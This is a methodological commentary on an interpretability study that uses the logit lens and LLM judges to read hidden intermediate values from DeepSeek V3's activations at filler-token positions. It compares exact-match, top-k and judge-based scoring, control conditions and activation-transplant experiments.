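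The person or model interpreting the list may also do some of the computing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read Brauer and colleagues' lists for DeepSeek V3's atomic-number problems, it named both numbers in 82.3% of cases. Without the non-numeric tokens, such as element names, it named both in only 36.4%, close to the 35.2% of cases in which both numbers were already at the top of the list.

Brauer and colleagues then replaced the two correct numbers with random ones and kept the other tokens. Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases. They conclude that Sonnet selects answers from the list rather than generating them, but in these cases it presumably worked out the numbers from clues such as the elements' names. On systems of equations with meaningless variable names, where the list contains no such clues, Sonnet scored 82.6%, barely more than the 82.1% from the list alone.

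## One experiment scored by several criteria

The filler-token study by Brauer and colleagues scores the same readouts by exact match, by looser cutoffs and by a language model's judgment. It also includes shuffled lists and interventions. Readers can compare these standards directly because they lead to different verdicts on the same activations.

### Tasks and pipeline

The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Between the question and the answer, the prompt included filler, such as ten dots or the numbers from 1 to 10. Filler contains no information about the problem, but the model computes a residual stream at each filler position and can use it to work on the answer. The table shows the four kinds of problem and the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

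| Task | Example | Hidden value | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Atomic number of silicon plus 62 | 14 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus atomic number of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% | 24% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61% | 70% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21; what is 2·cad − 29? | 79 | 31% | 61% |

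Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics. Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For the readouts, they used copies of both models with most weights compressed to 4 bits.

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run the model and store the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
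2. Apply the logit lens to each cell in the second half of the model, layers 30 to 60.
3. Subtract each token's average probability at that cell over all problems, and keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Add up each token's scores over all the cells and keep the top 50 tokens.
5. Look for the hidden value in this list directly, or give the list to a judge.

A direct match on a numerical task compares the target only with the other numbers in the list. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, returned a main answer and up to ten backup guesses. A judge succeeded at top-5 if the target was among its first five guesses.

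### Five cutoffs and three readers

These results are for DeepSeek V3 on problems it answered correctly, pooled over several types and lengths of filler. For two-fact addition, both addends must meet the criterion.

| Task | Reader | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact | Direct match | 63.4% | 84.8% | 91.3% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| One-fact | Haiku | 74.2% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
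| One-fact | Sonnet | 83.7% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Two-fact | Direct match | 0% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Two-fact | Haiku | 0% | 51.1% | 67.5% | 75.8% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact | Sonnet | 0% | 82.3% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Someone who saw only the 0% for two-fact addition would conclude that the lens can't read the addends. The 35.2% suggests that DeepSeek V3 seldom has both in readable form, while the 76.5% suggests that it usually does. Sonnet's 82.3% gives the impression that an auditor could find both almost every time without needing a long list of candidates.

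The 0% is an artefact of the score, because two different numbers can't both rank first. For a pair, the equivalent of exact match is top-2, which requires the two addends to outrank every other number, including their sum. In the 946 problems that failed this test, the first addend was still in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0% of the time. When the second was present, its median rank was 3. So most of the failures narrowly missed the top two.

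The type of filler also matters. With ten dots, 34.0% of problems pass top-2 and 63.1% pass top-10, while the pooled figures are 35.2% and 76.5%. Comparing the pooled top-2 figure with the ten-dot top-10 figure would understate the effect of the cutoff.

Exact-match scores are much higher when each addend is read from its own cell. In the ten-dot condition, the top number at the best cell for each addend was correct in 78.7% of problems for the first addend and 57.8% for the second. Both must therefore have been correct in at least 78.7 + 57.8 − 100 = 36.5% of problems, slightly more than the 34.0% that pass top-2 in the pooled list. So requiring the correct number to rank first doesn't explain why the pooled score is zero. The comparison somewhat favours the single cells, because finding the best ones requires knowing the true addends.

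With only one hidden value, exact match is possible but can still mislead. When the filler grows from ten dots to a hundred, exact match on one-fact addition falls from 66.0% to 40.6%, while top-5 accuracy barely changes, from 92.9% to 94.8%. Judged by exact match alone, more filler would seem to make the fact much harder to read. Exact match probably falls because other numbers compete with the fact for first place. When the fact missed the top two, the top number was most often the number that the prompt adds to it, such as 62 in the silicon example, and often the sum.

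Some results in the paper differ even under the same criterion. For Kimi K2 with ten dots, one table gives a top-2 rate of 64.8% for 324 problems and another gives 72.4% for 330. The second table has 29 more successes but only six more problems, so the two tables presumably come from different runs. A gap of a few points between two conditions is therefore weak evidence that the conditions differ.

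### What a judge's score measures

Sonnet's lead over direct matching on two-fact addition is too large to be noise. In the ten-dot condition, Sonnet's two main answers were both right in 82.4% of problems, but both addends were among the ten highest-ranked numbers in only 63.1%. So in at least 19.3% of problems, both answers were right even though at least one addend wasn't among those ten. Sonnet must have found the missing number further down the list or inferred it from other tokens.

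Sonnet may be inferring the value, because if a list contains the word "tungsten", Sonnet can supply the atomic number 74 itself, whether or not DeepSeek V3 retrieved it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives an example of the same difficulty in a small sum. Just before a model wrote a carry of 1, the Jacobian lens ranked five variants of the word "carry" highest and the digit 1 only 82nd. A top-10 criterion would count this as a failure. But a judge could easily guess 1, since adding two digits never carries more than 1, and would get credit for the answer even though the lens ranked it so low.

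In the two controls for inference, Sonnet saw either the numbers alone or the whole list with random numbers in place of the addends. The figures are the share of problems in which both of Sonnet's main answers were right. The results for Kimi K2 show how much the outcome depends on the model.

| What Sonnet saw | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
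| Addends replaced | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge (direct top-2) | 35.2% | 74.1% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude from these controls that Sonnet needs both the addends and the context. This holds for at least some problems. The two control conditions succeeded on 36.4% and 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's problems. Even if these successes never overlapped, they would cover only 75.6% of the problems, so at least 6.7% required both kinds of token.

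Sonnet scored 39.2% without the addends, so the paper's claim that it selects answers from the list instead of generating them is too strong. The random integers that replaced the addends may have misled it, so this score could understate how much Sonnet can infer from names. Deleting the addends without replacing them would be a better test. For Kimi K2, direct matches alone reach 74.1%, so the evidence that the model computed the numbers depends much less on the judge.

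The judge's success also depends on how its instructions are worded. The prompt that the paper calls neutral said that the tokens came from a model doing a calculation and asked which two numbers it was thinking about, which revealed both the type and the number of the targets. In the letter-position task, a more specific prompt said that the hidden value was a city. With DeepSeek V3's ten-dot lists, this raised Haiku's success from 78.9% to 89.4% at top-2 and from 64.2% to 83.5% at top-1. The token lists were the same under both prompts, so the readout itself had not improved.

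*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives its judge, an auditor model, more help by supplying both the top logit-lens tokens and prior information about the secret it has to guess. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines models that describe another model's activations in words, and finds results consistent with the describing models using their own knowledge instead of the activations. It was therefore important that Brauer and colleagues withheld the question from the judge, which could otherwise have answered it without the list.

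A judge can also do worse than direct matching. At all three lengths of counting filler, Haiku's ten guesses on two-fact addition contained both addends less often than the ten highest-ranked numbers did. For example, with the numbers from 1 to 25 as filler, Haiku scored 83.7% and direct matching scored 89.5%. A judge's score therefore measures how well that judge can use the list. This is a sensible measure for an auditor who plans to use the same judge, but it can be higher or lower than the share of lists that contain the value.

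### Shuffled lists

The team tested how often a judge would succeed by guessing. They gave it the token list from another problem in the same condition and scored its answers against the original problem's targets. On one-fact addition with ten dots, Haiku's score fell from 74.6% to 0.6% at top-1 and from 96.6% to 4.3% at top-10. On two-fact addition, Haiku's top-2 score fell from 56.1% to 0% and Sonnet's from 82.4% to 0%.

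These results show that the judges don't succeed by naming common values or exploiting the instructions. The judges could still be inferring the numbers from element names, because the shuffle moves the names along with the numbers. Given a list from the problem about tungsten and carbon, a judge would answer 74 and 6 whether it read the numbers or worked them out from the names, and both answers would be wrong for the problem the list was paired with. The numbers-only and replacement controls are therefore much more informative about what the judge contributes.

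The shuffled rates for judges also can't be used as a chance rate for direct matches, which the paper gives only for the system of equations and only at top-5. The following table uses the example chain from the first table, where doubling 50 gives 100, subtracting 21 gives 79, doubling gives 158, and subtracting 29 gives the answer, 129.

| Step in the chain | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Top-5, another problem's list |
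|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given value (50) | 0% | 2% | 21.9% | 51% | 1.3% |
| First product (100) | 3% | 11% | 41.8% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Hidden variable (79) | 55% | 82% | 94.8% | 97% | 1.3% |
| Second product (158) | 30% | 61% | 85.6% | 93% | 0.5% |
| Answer (129) | 6% | 22% | 65.0% | 80% | 0.6% |

The shuffled rates are too low for chance to explain any top-5 figure in the table. The given value is absent by exact match, but it appears in its own problem's top-5 list about 17 times as often as in another problem's. The lists therefore carry information about the given value, although the later steps nearly always rank above it.

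The top-10 criterion gives the strongest evidence for each step, but it is the least useful to a reader who doesn't know the answer. The ten numbers often include several steps of the chain, and nothing indicates which one is the hidden variable. A reader who takes the top number gets the hidden variable 55% of the time. When the top number is something else, it is the second product in 67% of cases and the answer in another 14%. Only about 2% of all top numbers are unrelated to the problem, so the reader still learns something true about the computation in many cases that fail exact match.

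For two-fact addition, we can estimate a rough chance rate by ranking the numbers from 1 to 100 at random. Both addends would be in the top two in one problem out of 4,950, and in the top ten in 45 out of 4,950, or 0.9%. The observed rates of 35.2% and 76.5% are far too high for chance to plausibly explain.

But real lists may share certain numbers, and this is most likely with counting filler, where direct matching also does best. With ten counting tokens, both addends reach the top ten in 80.4% of problems, compared with 63.1% for ten dots. The missing control might show that part of this difference comes from numbers that appear in every list. Brauer and colleagues published the token lists, so anyone could check this without running the models again.

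### Problems the model got wrong

All the rates in the first results table come from problems the model answered correctly. For two-fact addition with ten dots, that is 244 out of 1,000 problems. The team's stated reason is that correct examples have a well-defined target. This isn't convincing for the addends, because 74 and 6 are the right values to look for even if the model wrongly answers 81.

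A better reason is that a missing addend is easier to interpret when the model answered correctly. If the answer is wrong, the model may never have retrieved the number, in which case the lens should not show it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which compares two lenses, similarly keeps only the multi-hop and multilingual questions that the model can answer correctly. However, an auditor often doesn't know which answers are correct and needs the rate for all of them.

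An appendix to the filler-token study gives the data needed to calculate this rate for DeepSeek V3 with ten dots. The last column of the table averages the two groups, weighted by size.

| Task | Correct answers: direct top-2 | Wrong answers: direct top-2 | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 80.6% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Two-fact addition | 34.0% | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Names of elements | 77.1% | 83.7% | 78.2% |
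| Names of capitals | 58.3% | 47.9% | 54.1% |

Selecting for correct answers raises the lens's score by a few points for capitals and one-fact addition, as one would expect, but lowers it considerably for two-fact addition. Brauer and colleagues attribute the drop to the sum, which competes with the addends for the top two places when the model answers correctly and mostly disappears when it doesn't.

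The sum can account for at most half of the gap between 34.0% and 55.4%. Deleting it from a list moves the numbers below it up by one place, so both addends can enter the top two only if they were already in the top three. The top-3 rate for correctly answered problems was 44.7%. Numbers close to the sum may also take up places, and the two groups of problems may contain different elements.

The finding that the sum disappears when the model fails also depends on the cutoff. The correct sum is in the top two for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 11. It is in the top ten for 54.1% and 15.3%, a ratio of about 3.5. The team's description of the sum as essentially absent when the model fails fits the top-two rates much better than the top-ten rates.

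They also infer that the model retrieved both facts but failed to combine them. The high rate for the addends supports the first part. Searching only for the correct sum is not enough to test the second, because a model that added 74 and 6 and got 81 would have combined the numbers without producing the correct sum. Searching the same lists for the answer the model gave would distinguish an incorrect addition from one that never took place.

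### Scoring the transplants

The study also tests whether the content of the filler positions affects the answer. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores keys and values for each token, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. The researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on two problems, a donor and a target, copied the keys and values at the donor's filler positions into the target's run, and let the model answer.

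In one-fact addition, the two problems differed only in the fact. For example, the target could be the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76), and the donor Mozart's age at death plus 62 (97). Complete success would mean that the model answers 97 to the silicon question. Across 500 pairs with a hundred dots, the donor's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11, but the model output it in only 13% of cases.

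The filler has a strong influence on the answer when measured by rank, but a modest one when measured by exact match, where 87% of the transplants failed. Both descriptions are accurate, so the two numbers should be reported together. The failures don't show that the model ignores the filler, because the original question about silicon remains in the prompt, where the model can still use it to answer. The exact-match rate rises to 22% when counting only pairs where the model had answered the donor problem correctly and the target problem incorrectly.

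The choice of score can change which effect is larger. On the system of equations, the donor's answer rose 221 places, from rank 236 to 15, compared with 85 places in one-fact addition. Yet the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4% of cases on the equations, about half as often as in one-fact addition. The two gains in rank are closer on a logarithmic scale, since the rank improved by a factor of about 16 for the equations and about 9 for one-fact addition.

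The donor's answer can also rise in rank because the transplant disrupts the model. Transplants on the system of equations changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, and more than four in five of those changes led to something other than the donor's answer. An edit that made the model less certain of its original answer might move many other numbers up the list, including the donor's. Measuring the rank of a number that belongs to neither problem would show how much of the rise is specific to the donor's answer.

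For two-fact addition, the team ran a different check that partly answers this objection. They used pairs of problems that share one addend and differ in the other, and transplanted only some of the 53 filler positions. With the lens, they had found the first addend at 12 of the 53 positions and the second at 16. A position counted if, at some layer, the lens's top number matched the addend in more than 15% of problems.

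| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | Other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | Other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Copying the 12 positions raised the donor's answer more than five times as far as copying the 41 did. If the transplants merely disrupted the model, copying more positions should do more damage. The result is good evidence that the lens points to the positions that matter, though the information stored there may include the element's name as well as its number.

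The share of the effect that these positions recover again depends on the score. Brauer and colleagues report that the 12 positions recover 93% of the rise in rank for the first addend and the 16 positions recover 85% for the second. When the score is how often the model gives the donor's answer, the shares are only 59% and 39%. These two shares are imprecise because they rest on about 18 successes out of 405 for the first addend and 5 out of 436 for the second. Still, they leave open whether the positions the lens identifies are enough to change the model's answer as often as the whole filler does.
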